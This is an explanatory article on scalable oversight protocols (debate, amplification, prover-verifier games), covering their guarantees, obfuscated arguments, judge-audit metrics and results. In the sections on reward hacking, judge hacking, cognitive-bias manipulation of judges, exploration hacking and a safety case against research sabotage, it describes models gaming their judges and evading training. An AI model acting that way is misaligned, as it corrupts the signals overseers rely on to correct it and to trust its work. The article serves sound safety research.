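# What debate, amplification and prover-verifier games still offer if their guarantees fail at scale

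## How debate, amplification and prover-verifier games are meant to work

Debate, amplification and prover-verifier games are oversight protocols, fixed procedures by which a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) assesses the output of a stronger model, often with AI help. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification in 2018, and a group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute proposed prover-verifier games in 2021. Developers train AI systems largely on judgments of the systems' work, and those judgments become unreliable once the work is too hard for the judge to assess. All three protocols are meant to address this problem.

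### Training on judgments

A program can score some tasks, such as playing Go or adding numbers. Most useful tasks can't be scored this way, so developers rely on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgments, and the first model learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model, whose verdict on each output supplies the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that developers would use one generation of model to judge the training of the next. The judge would then be weaker than the model it judges.

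RLHF has the same weakness when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training then produces models that merely sound truthful. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) mentions that raters can go wrong because of cognitive biases, a lack of the expertise needed to judge, for example, whether an injury was malpractice, or questions that take more computation than a person can manage, such as designing the best transit system.

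Reward hacking occurs when a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the grader instead of doing the task well. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including bad answers that the judge consistently overrates. Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors observed this on math problems for which they had the correct answers but the judge did not. As training against a weaker AI judge went on, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, so they needed the correct answers to know when to stop.

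The three protocols share a remedy, which is to put some of the stronger model's ability to work on the judge's side.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two models, usually called Alice and Bob. Both receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins. A single model can play both parts, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may give the same one, although many later experiments assign each model an answer to defend.

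One of the paper's worked examples, counting prime numbers, also works at a small scale. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 100, and the judge is willing to do only a few additions and test one number. Alice answers 26, which is one too many. The rules require her to split the claim, so she says there are 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob has done the count and challenges the 11. Alice splits it into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob challenges the 5. Four more challenges bring them to the number 91, which Alice must now claim is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and awards the game to Bob. If Alice had said 25 and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge, and any series of challenges would have ended at a number she had classified correctly.

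The judge never counted the primes, and doubling the range would add only one round. A debate over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 300 digits, would take about a thousand rounds, provided that Alice and Bob could do the counting.

Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If a single model can give it a piece of evidence, it can settle those in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check, as the factor 7 proves that 91 is not prime. On the paper's analogy, NP is also the limit for ordinary reinforcement learning from a judge, because the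 model may find a solution that the judge could not have found, but the judge has to recognise it as good. A claim like "there are exactly 25 primes" has no obvious short proof that the judge could check.

Debate goes further because Bob can reply. Alice is right if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. In symbols this is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where q is the question, the x's are the statements and H is the judge. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, these formulas capture exactly the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Examples are perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running a deterministic simulation for an exponential number of steps. Theorists generally believe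 that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate produces the right answer.

The judge can also decide after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice write out the value of every gate in a logic circuit and let Bob name one gate that Alice got wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify Bob's gate and 3 give that gate's claimed output and its two inputs.

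From here on, "guarantee" means a theoretical result like these, showing that under stated assumptions the protocol leads the judge to correct verdicts. These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge is a program that never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues themselves call the complexity results "analogies only". Later theory relaxes some of these assumptions. For instance, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater with polynomial resources can beat a dishonest one with unlimited resources.

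The arguments look quite different when the judges are people. In an example from the same 2018 paper, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. They could have made many other arguments, about beaches, jet lag or the weather in January. The judge hears only one line of argument out of all the possible ones, and has to trust that a strong debater with a better one would have used it.

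Debate works only if, in the paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. It fails, for example, if Alice can build an obfuscated argument, which is known to contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. It may also depend on who is judging. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate makes good judges better and biased judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere in between. The paper supports this threshold only with intuition, though the intuition is plausible.

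### Amplification

In amplification, the model assists a human instead of arguing against an opponent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a human expert, H, works with several copies of X, the model being trained. When a question is too hard to answer directly, H thinks of easier questions whose answers would help, asks copies of X, and combines their answers. The developers then train X to give the combined answer on its own, a step usually called distillation. H then has better assistants, and the cycle repeats.

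In the primes example, X starts by answering at random and is no help. But H can tell unaided whether a single number such as 7 is prime, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then count the primes in a range of two numbers by asking X about each and adding the results. X learns those answers too, so H can move on to ranges of four, then eight. Seven doublings are enough to cover the numbers up to 100. When H is asked how many primes there are up to 100, one copy of X reports 15 up to 50, another reports 10 above 50, and H adds them. X then learns to answer "25" directly.

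The only standard for a good answer is what H would conclude with this much help, not a table of primes, so the method is attractive for questions that have no answer key. The paper's example is a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. H might ask copies of X about costs, risks and which riders each design would serve badly, and would then have to weigh the replies, which takes value judgments as well as facts. X is supposed to learn those judgments along with the skill of answering such questions. To save H's time, the developers also train a model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and they use it to produce most of the training data.

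The argument for amplification is inductive. Suppose X, at some stage, answers the way H would want. Then H directing several copies of X should give better answers that are still the kind H would want, and a new X that faithfully imitates the group should keep that property. After enough rounds, the result would be a single fast model that approximates an enormous team of copies of H.

The inductive step can fail because sound parts combine into an unsound whole or because X imitates the group imperfectly. In Christiano and colleagues' own runs, X was always somewhat less accurate than the group it was copying, and the group did slightly worse on deeper questions than X did one level down, because it needed several correct replies at once. The loss was slight in their tasks, but small errors can accumulate over many replies. If X were right about single numbers 99 times in 100, with independent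 errors that nothing later corrected, all the replies behind a count over 64 numbers would be right only about 53 times in 100.

Their experiments covered five toy problems. In one, X had to add up a function over all the inputs that match a pattern, a sum that splits into two halves much as the prime count does. X learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. But a hard-coded program played the part of H, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

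In theory, amplification and debate can solve about the same problems, since PSPACE can be defined through either long adversarial games or deep recursion. But in practice, a judge who can compare any two destinations can settle the vacation question in a two-turn debate, because Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification has to work through the whole list, and H has to think of the right subquestions.

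### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between two networks, a prover and a verifier, on yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier, which is trusted but limited, for answering correctly. It rewards the prover, which is more powerful but untrusted, whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". The two networks' interests therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

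Let the question be whether a number can be split into smaller factors. For 91 the prover can send the number 7, and the verifier divides and accepts. For 89, which is prime, the prover still wants a "yes" and will send something, but every candidate factor leaves a remainder and the verifier rejects. This little procedure has both of the properties that theorists demand of a proof system:

- Completeness: whenever the correct answer is "yes", some prover can always convince the verifier of it.
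- Soundness: when the correct answer is "no", no prover whatsoever can trick the verifier into "yes".

Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that accepts every claim is complete and one that rejects every claim is sound, but neither is useful. Anil and colleagues restate the two properties as perfect recall and perfect precision. With the right prover, the verifier should be able to accept every true claim (recall), and no prover should be able to make it accept a false one (precision).

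A person designed the check in the factor example, but in a prover-verifier game the two networks are meant to arrive at a sound way of checking through training. They did so on a toy task in which the verifier could look at only part of a small image and had to decide whether the image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the location of the plus or, if there was none, of the most plus-like patch, which the verifier then rejected. In later versions of the game, one language model writes out solutions and a weaker one learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

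Whether the promise holds depends on who commits to a strategy first and when the verifier sees the problem. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can adopt one that always gives that problem's answer, and it learns nothing about checking. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier commits first and the problem appears afterwards, every equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy) is complete and sound. If both commit simultaneously, before seeing the problem, a sound protocol is one equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues still trained their networks in this simultaneous setting, because the verifier-first setting requires a lot of computation. They then tested the result by freezing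 the verifier and continuing to train the prover against it, and anyone who relies on such a verifier would be wise to do the same.

### Training use and inference use

All three proposals are primarily ways to train a model. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the debate can stop as soon as the models have stated their answers, because the prospect of a debate has already shaped them. Amplification discards the subquestions after training, and the finished X can answer a counting question without splitting it into halves. Prover-verifier games have also been used mainly for training, according to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. But one can also run a protocol only at inference, when someone wants a question answered. In debate, for example, two existing models argue, a judge reads the exchange and decides, and no model is trained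 on the verdict.

Much of the evidence on debate comes from inference tests, which run models without training them to debate, so it bears only indirectly on the guarantees. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory covers only debaters whose training against the judge has converged. They tested off-the-shelf models and offered the results as a proxy. Poor results may mean only that the debaters never learned to debate. Good results can also mislead, because debaters that haven't trained against a judge have had no chance to learn its weaknesses. In the 2026 training experiments on mathematics, a critic (a model that looks for flaws in another model's answer and reports them to the judge) learned to win nearly every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited its word count. An inference test would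 probably have missed this judge hacking (reward hacking aimed at the judge of a protocol).

Experiments commonly compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single model (or in their study often a person) argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions, and half the time the experimenters assign it the wrong answer. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge relies on one expert who can't be trusted and has no opponent to expose it. As Zhang and colleagues observe, anyone who asks a chatbot to defend its answer is in much the same position as the judge, except that the chatbot's answer isn't assigned at random. Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors suspect that random assignment makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, so a developer learns less from debate beating consultancy than from comparing debate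 with the judge answering alone. They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

The guarantees of debate, amplification and prover-verifier games rest on assumptions that must keep holding as models get stronger. In debate, lies must stay harder to tell than to refute. In amplification, people must keep finding useful ways to divide a task, and the copies must stay faithful. In prover-verifier games, training must settle on a sound way of checking, not just one that the current prover has failed to beat. Nobody has shown that these conditions will hold for models far more capable than their judges. But a developer who wants raters to catch more errors in this month's model doesn't need a theorem about PSPACE, only a procedure that works with the current models and judges. What can these methods still offer that developer if the guarantees fail at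 scale?

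## Which benefits depend on the guarantees and which do not

How much the guarantees matter depends on what the method is used for. A team that wants its raters to catch more mistakes may run the same debate as a company that wants to show that its research agent won't sabotage anything, but the company has to assume far more about the debate. Six assumptions recur in the theory of debate, and amplification and prover-verifier games need similar ones.

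- Honest play wins: at equilibrium, the models give correct answers.
- Training gets there: the training process actually reaches that equilibrium, and doesn't stall at some worse strategy.
- Flaws are affordable: an honest model can locate the error in a false argument with roughly the computing power its opponent has.
- The task splits: the question breaks down into smaller ones that a person can judge, and the answers to those settle it.
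- Errors are not systematic: the judge's mistakes are scattered, and no type of claim or style of argument reliably produces them.
- Human input is good enough: people, or a model that stands in for them, usually recognise the right answer to the small questions that reach them.

The assumptions depend on each other. For example, honest play can't win if the honest side can't feasibly find the flaw in its opponent's argument, which is the best-known difficulty with debate.

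### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials of debate with people as the debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, or made a vague statement and decided later what they had meant by it. New rules dealt with these tricks, but the researchers found none that dealt with obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 100-step argument. One step is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong because he has a good argument of his own, but neither he nor Alice knows which of her steps fails. The judge has time to check one step. Whichever step Bob names, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step, and Bob's objection looks baseless. Even with time to check ten steps, the chance is only 10%.

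The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. If all 100 of Alice's steps are true and Bob is lying, he can say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it, which is what an honest Bob would say if there were one. Any step the judge checks will be right, but 99 in 100 would also be right if Alice's argument had one false step, so one check won't reveal the difference. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for physics problems, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step before the honest side could win, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

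In the 2018 debate about counting primes, Bob could trace Alice's error to a single number because he had done the count himself. If he couldn't locate the error, the debate would fail. In one of Barnes and Christiano's illustrations, the question is whether a very large number is prime. Bob runs a quick test which proves that it isn't. Alice insists that it is and splits her claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below some point X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors, and that may be far beyond his ability. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would survive a real debate, since Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. Their physics arguments contained no such clue, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest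 debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

In their view, the judge can still trust an argument small enough to search, or one so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are false. If at least ten of an argument's 100 steps had to be false before its conclusion failed, 20 random checks would find a false step in a failed argument about 90% of the time. A developer who can check every step doesn't need an elaborate debate. Both models can instead write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them line by line.

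Debate loses much of its theoretical reach if the debaters have realistic limits. In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that debate could reach all of PSPACE, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano put the reach of realistically limited debaters at MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may flip coins. The 2018 paper gave NP as the limit for ordinary reinforcement learning from a judge.

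### Three repairs and what they cost

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate describes a method that limits how much computation the honest debater needs. Suppose a model has to judge whether each of 500 studies on caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw. One debater, Alice, writes out all 500 verdicts, the other, Bob, picks one he thinks is wrong, and a person checks that study. For a task of T such steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, and people answer a constant number of questions however large T is.

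The drawback is that somebody must be able to write out the whole task in steps that a person could judge. Models often store knowledge in a more compact form. A model trained on millions of examples may recognise a pattern at once, while a justification in human-sized steps could be as long as the training data. If Alice instead splits the question into subquestions that only a model could answer, she can make claims that neither model can check, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

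In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his estimate for the claim that was split. In the last round, the judge also rules directly on the remaining claim. Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she doesn't.

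If Alice doesn't know where her flaw lies, she can't profit from it under these rules. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob can efficiently produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Her guesses about his errors are then no better than chance, so lying earns her a reward of about zero, while an honest Alice can get a positive one.

But the honest Alice can do so only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts don't overturn its conclusion. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but a dishonest Bob gives each one a probability of 99%. He is off by only one percentage point on each, too little for Alice to exploit. Yet if the steps are independent, his estimates multiply out to 37%, so he can reject a true conclusion without being badly wrong about any step. In a stable argument, if Bob gives each subclaim 90%, he should give the main claim, say, 95%.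 Many independent pieces of evidence for one conclusion behave this way, unlike a chain of deductions. When no stable argument exists, lying still brings no advantage, but the protocol may fail to give an answer. Nobody knows how often real questions have stable arguments.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. In her view, one could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was crediting the honest ones among them. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, suspected that most people who had followed the problem hadn't seen it that way and should change their views significantly.

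Barnes seems right about usefulness. A developer would like to have long proofs checked when every step has to hold, but the stability condition rules those proofs out. For someone who worries mainly about accepting falsehoods, a protocol that abstains is still better than one that a liar can beat. Irving, who agreed with much of what Barnes wrote, added a further condition, that Bob must know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

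The newest repair, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), quantifies stability. In the paper's example, Alice defends a statistical assumption on the ground that most published papers in the field support it. If she reports that two thirds do when there is no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported one by picking at random from her two thirds. If she reports 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported one could change the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can instead show that her claim is too sensitive to such errors, and she loses.

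The sensitivity, written ρ, is 4 in the two-thirds case. In a debate with d levels, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching a lie, so the developer has to repeat the debate about ρᵈ times, and somewhat more to be nearly sure of catching one. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 repetitions, compared with more than nine billion claims at the bottom of a full tree with 99 branches at every split. The chain of 100 steps has a sensitivity of 100, which corresponds to the 1% chance given earlier.

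This protocol covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, but it makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and on each question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers queries. Fragile arguments therefore take a lot of work to resolve under any such protocol, and researchers would have to assume more about how people judge to reduce that work substantially.

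### Judges who err in a predictable direction

The judge's time is a smaller obstacle than the debaters' computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, and it can't grow more slowly if the answer depends on every bit of the question. The 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates are therefore not unusual. The count leaves out the debaters' work, though, since Alice has to write the transcript and Bob has to check it gate by gate.

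It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. The judge checks only the one gate that Bob names, so an error there makes the verdict wrong, even if the judge would have been right about every other gate.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Suppose that a judge is right about 98% of claims, and that the remaining 2% all involve conditional probabilities. This judge looks excellent on a random sample of claims. But Alice chooses how to split her argument, so she can put the falsehood in a claim about conditional probabilities.

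*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility that debaters would learn to exploit a "bug" in the human judge, and left open how gracefully debate fails when the judge is imperfect. Voudouris, Witte and Akata took up the problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they argue that the judge's reliability on the worst claims an adversary could reach is crucial, and they consider juries as a remedy. A majority vote can correct errors that jurors make separately, but not those they share. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right verdict 78% of the time, and seven do so 87% of the time. But on a claim that fools each juror 70% of the time, the jury of seven is wrong 87% of the time.

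*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a test of panels made up of copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave each copy either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic, and half the panels had a misinformed majority. After reading a debate on a related factual question, panels of three voted correctly 54% of the time and panels of seven 56%, so the vote mostly reflected which belief had the majority. When judges were tested singly, reading the debate lowered the accuracy of the misinformed ones from 13% to 8%. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussing the case raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, but those judges had also been given varied personas, so the researchers can't say which difference helped.

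People have exploitable habits as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side tried to sway the reader with padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong first impression, while the underlying evidence stayed the same. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. The result probably overstates the danger in some ways, because Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody in the debate could point out the manipulation, and because they kept only manipulations that had moved at least one AI judge. It probably also understates the danger, because they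 wrote the manipulations from a rubric, while a model in training could try thousands of variations and keep whatever worked.

### A safety case needs nearly everything

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to a sealed-off data centre, where the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues focus on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results in safety research. They propose to train the agent through debate, keep training it this way while it works, and argue from this that it is honest enough.

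The argument has four parts: training has reached something close to the equilibrium of the debate game; at that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps that fraction small after deployment; and the agent can't do unacceptable damage with the few errors that remain. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and can get away with a bad one 1% of the time, it can take about ten bad actions, and the developers must show that effective sabotage would take many more than ten. They have to assume that the agent will make those ten as harmful as it can, since they don't know where the reward signal fails.

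The argument uses all six assumptions, and several have little support. To show that training succeeds, a developer must rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to do this reliably. They relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to handle obfuscated arguments. That method requires stability, for which they list no evidence. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts, because people would have to judge the small questions without systematic bias and a model would then have to imitate those people faithfully. Irving, one of the authors, has remarked elsewhere that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, a bias that could affect their judgments of AI safety research. Buhl and colleagues themselves call the argument "not that strong with current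 techniques".

The continued training and the sealed data centre work only where a few errors are tolerable. If one bad action could be catastrophic, a small error rate does not give enough protection, and the case fails even if all six assumptions hold.

### A better label needs much less

The safety case deals with a system whose mistakes people might never be able to detect. Much of the work developers supervise today is easier to check. For example, an AI agent fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits the change for review. A competent engineer with a week to review the change could almost certainly tell whether it is good and whether it opens a security hole, but the agent submits hundreds of changes and the engineer has 15 minutes for each.

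Oversight of this kind is a matter of degree. The developer decides how much review time each action gets, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewer will notice. A critic improves oversight if it raises the share of bad changes caught in those 15 minutes from 50% to 65%, and it saves reviewers time if it helps them catch the same 50% in five minutes. Faster review also means that agents wait less for approval and that labels reach the training process while they are still current. None of these gains requires an equilibrium, and a critic can still be useful even if it misses every obfuscated flaw. Barnes and Christiano similarly describe obfuscation as a quantitative limitation. They think debate may let people verify arguments too large to follow unaided, but that these arguments may still have to be small compared with the computing power used for training.

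The argument does not cover actions that might be so subtle that no feasible amount of review would settle whether they are safe, because making review take less effort would not help with those. Such actions seem unlikely to be the usual case for models not far beyond human ability. A dangerous action seems much more likely to slip past a 15-minute review than past a review that used the whole project's budget.

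How much a use relies on the assumptions depends largely on whether a model is trained against the judge's verdict and whether anyone relies on that verdict where nobody can check it. A labelling team can measure its gain on a sample of outputs with known flaws. Once those labels become a reward, a habit that caused the raters two errors in 100 can come to dominate the model's output. But the developer needs honest work to keep scoring better only until training ends. Kenton and colleagues reduced reward hacking with debate training on mathematics without having to show that their models had reached an equilibrium. Someone who wants checkable answers needs a verifier that remains reliable against the provers it will be used with. A developer can test this with a frozen verifier, as Anil and colleagues did.

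Evaluation and red-teaming depend least on the guarantees. In an evaluation, the experimenters know the correct answers, so they learn something about the judge even when a debate misleads it. In red-teaming, a flaw that a person has confirmed is real however the critic came to report it, although finding no flaws is weak evidence that none exist. An experiment can also support a more ambitious use without relying on that use's assumptions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests only whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in domains where the researchers can verify the answers, and presents this as a narrow prerequisite for a safety case.

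In the table, "now" means the assumption has to hold for present models, judges and tasks, where a developer can test it. "Always" marks a scaling assumption, which must keep holding as models get stronger, including on questions whose answers nobody can check.

| Use | Honest play wins | Training gets there | Flaws are affordable | The task splits | Errors are not systematic | Human input is good enough |
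|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people label outputs | no | no | now, for enough flaws to matter | no | now | now |
| Training reward | now, while training runs | no | now | no | now, under training pressure | now |
| Checkable answers | now | now | now | now, into steps the checker can follow | now, against new provers | now |
| Evaluation with ground truth | no | no | no | no | no | no |
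| Red-teaming | no | no | no | no | no | now, to confirm each find |
| Safety case | always | always | always | always, and stably | always | always |

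## Testing whether a critic will help a given judge

A critic is worth using only if it helps the specific judge on the specific kind of task it will be used for. A developer can check this beforehand on a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend this audit in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, the same protocol helped some judges a lot and others not at all.

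### The audit

1. Collect answers that the stronger model has written to tasks of the intended kind, and establish the ground truth for each.
2. Have the judge label every answer correct or incorrect, seeing only the task and the answer.
3. Have the critic label the same answers.
4. Show the judge the critic's verdict and reasons, and have it label the answers again.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts where the critic was right with those where the critic was wrong, and read some of the judge's reasoning to see whether it checked the critic's claims or merely repeated them.

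The first step is hard because a critic will find mistakes in the benchmark as well as in the answers. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks, they flagged problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the tests required nine. A critic who predicts that a ten-value program will fail is right about the tests, even though the program is correct. In their earlier experiments on this benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to faulty specifications and tests. Math problems graded only on the final answer have a different defect. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same research, describes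 models that reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic who objected to those steps would be counted as mistaken.

The more items the audit includes, the smaller the benefit it can detect. With about 980 coding problems, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect differences of roughly 3 to 5 points on their main measure. With 120 puzzles, a 14-point gain had a 95% interval of 6 to 23 points.

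### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy alone can mislead when most answers are correct. If 70 answers in 100 are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 70% without catching any errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. Let *a* be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it accepts, *c* the correct answers it rejects and *d* the wrong answers it rejects. The F1 score is 2a/(2a + b + c) for correct answers and 2d/(2d + b + c) for wrong ones. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

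Matthews correlation uses the same four counts:

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

The choice of metric matters because macro-F1 depends partly on how often a judge labels answers "correct". In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this could favour debate. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct and the judge guesses. If it labels half the answers "correct", all four counts are 25 and macro-F1 is 0.50. If it labels 90% of them "correct", *a* and *b* are 45, *c* and *d* are 5, the two F1 scores are 0.64 and 0.17, and macro-F1 is about 0.40. (The commenter's figure, 0.18, was too low.) Matthews correlation is 0 in both cases. A consultant's one-sided speeches tend to make judges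 label answers "correct" more often, so consultancy could lose to debate on macro-F1 even if the judges were equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Performance gap recovered is the fraction of the gap between a baseline and a ground-truth ceiling that a method closes. If a judge alone is right 80% of the time and a critic raises that to 90%, the critic recovers half of the gap to 100%. The measure makes results on easy and hard tasks easier to compare, but it exaggerates small gains when the baseline is near the ceiling. For a judge that starts at 98%, a gain of one percentage point would also recover half the gap.

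### Five pairings of critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model that wrote and criticised answers and a weaker one that judged them. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, whose solutions can be scored by hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and then both sides gave speeches. The researchers mainly compared this with open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

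Debate gave a higher macro-F1 than consultancy, by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, 14.0 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points. The changes for the Gemini and Claude pairs were +1.4 and −0.2, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Their published error rates also yield plain accuracies, in per cent, on slightly different samples of the same tasks:

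| Stronger model / judge, task | Accept every answer | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 73.7 | 78.3 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5 | 75.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 60.5 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 67.7 | 83.3 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
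| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 77.6 |

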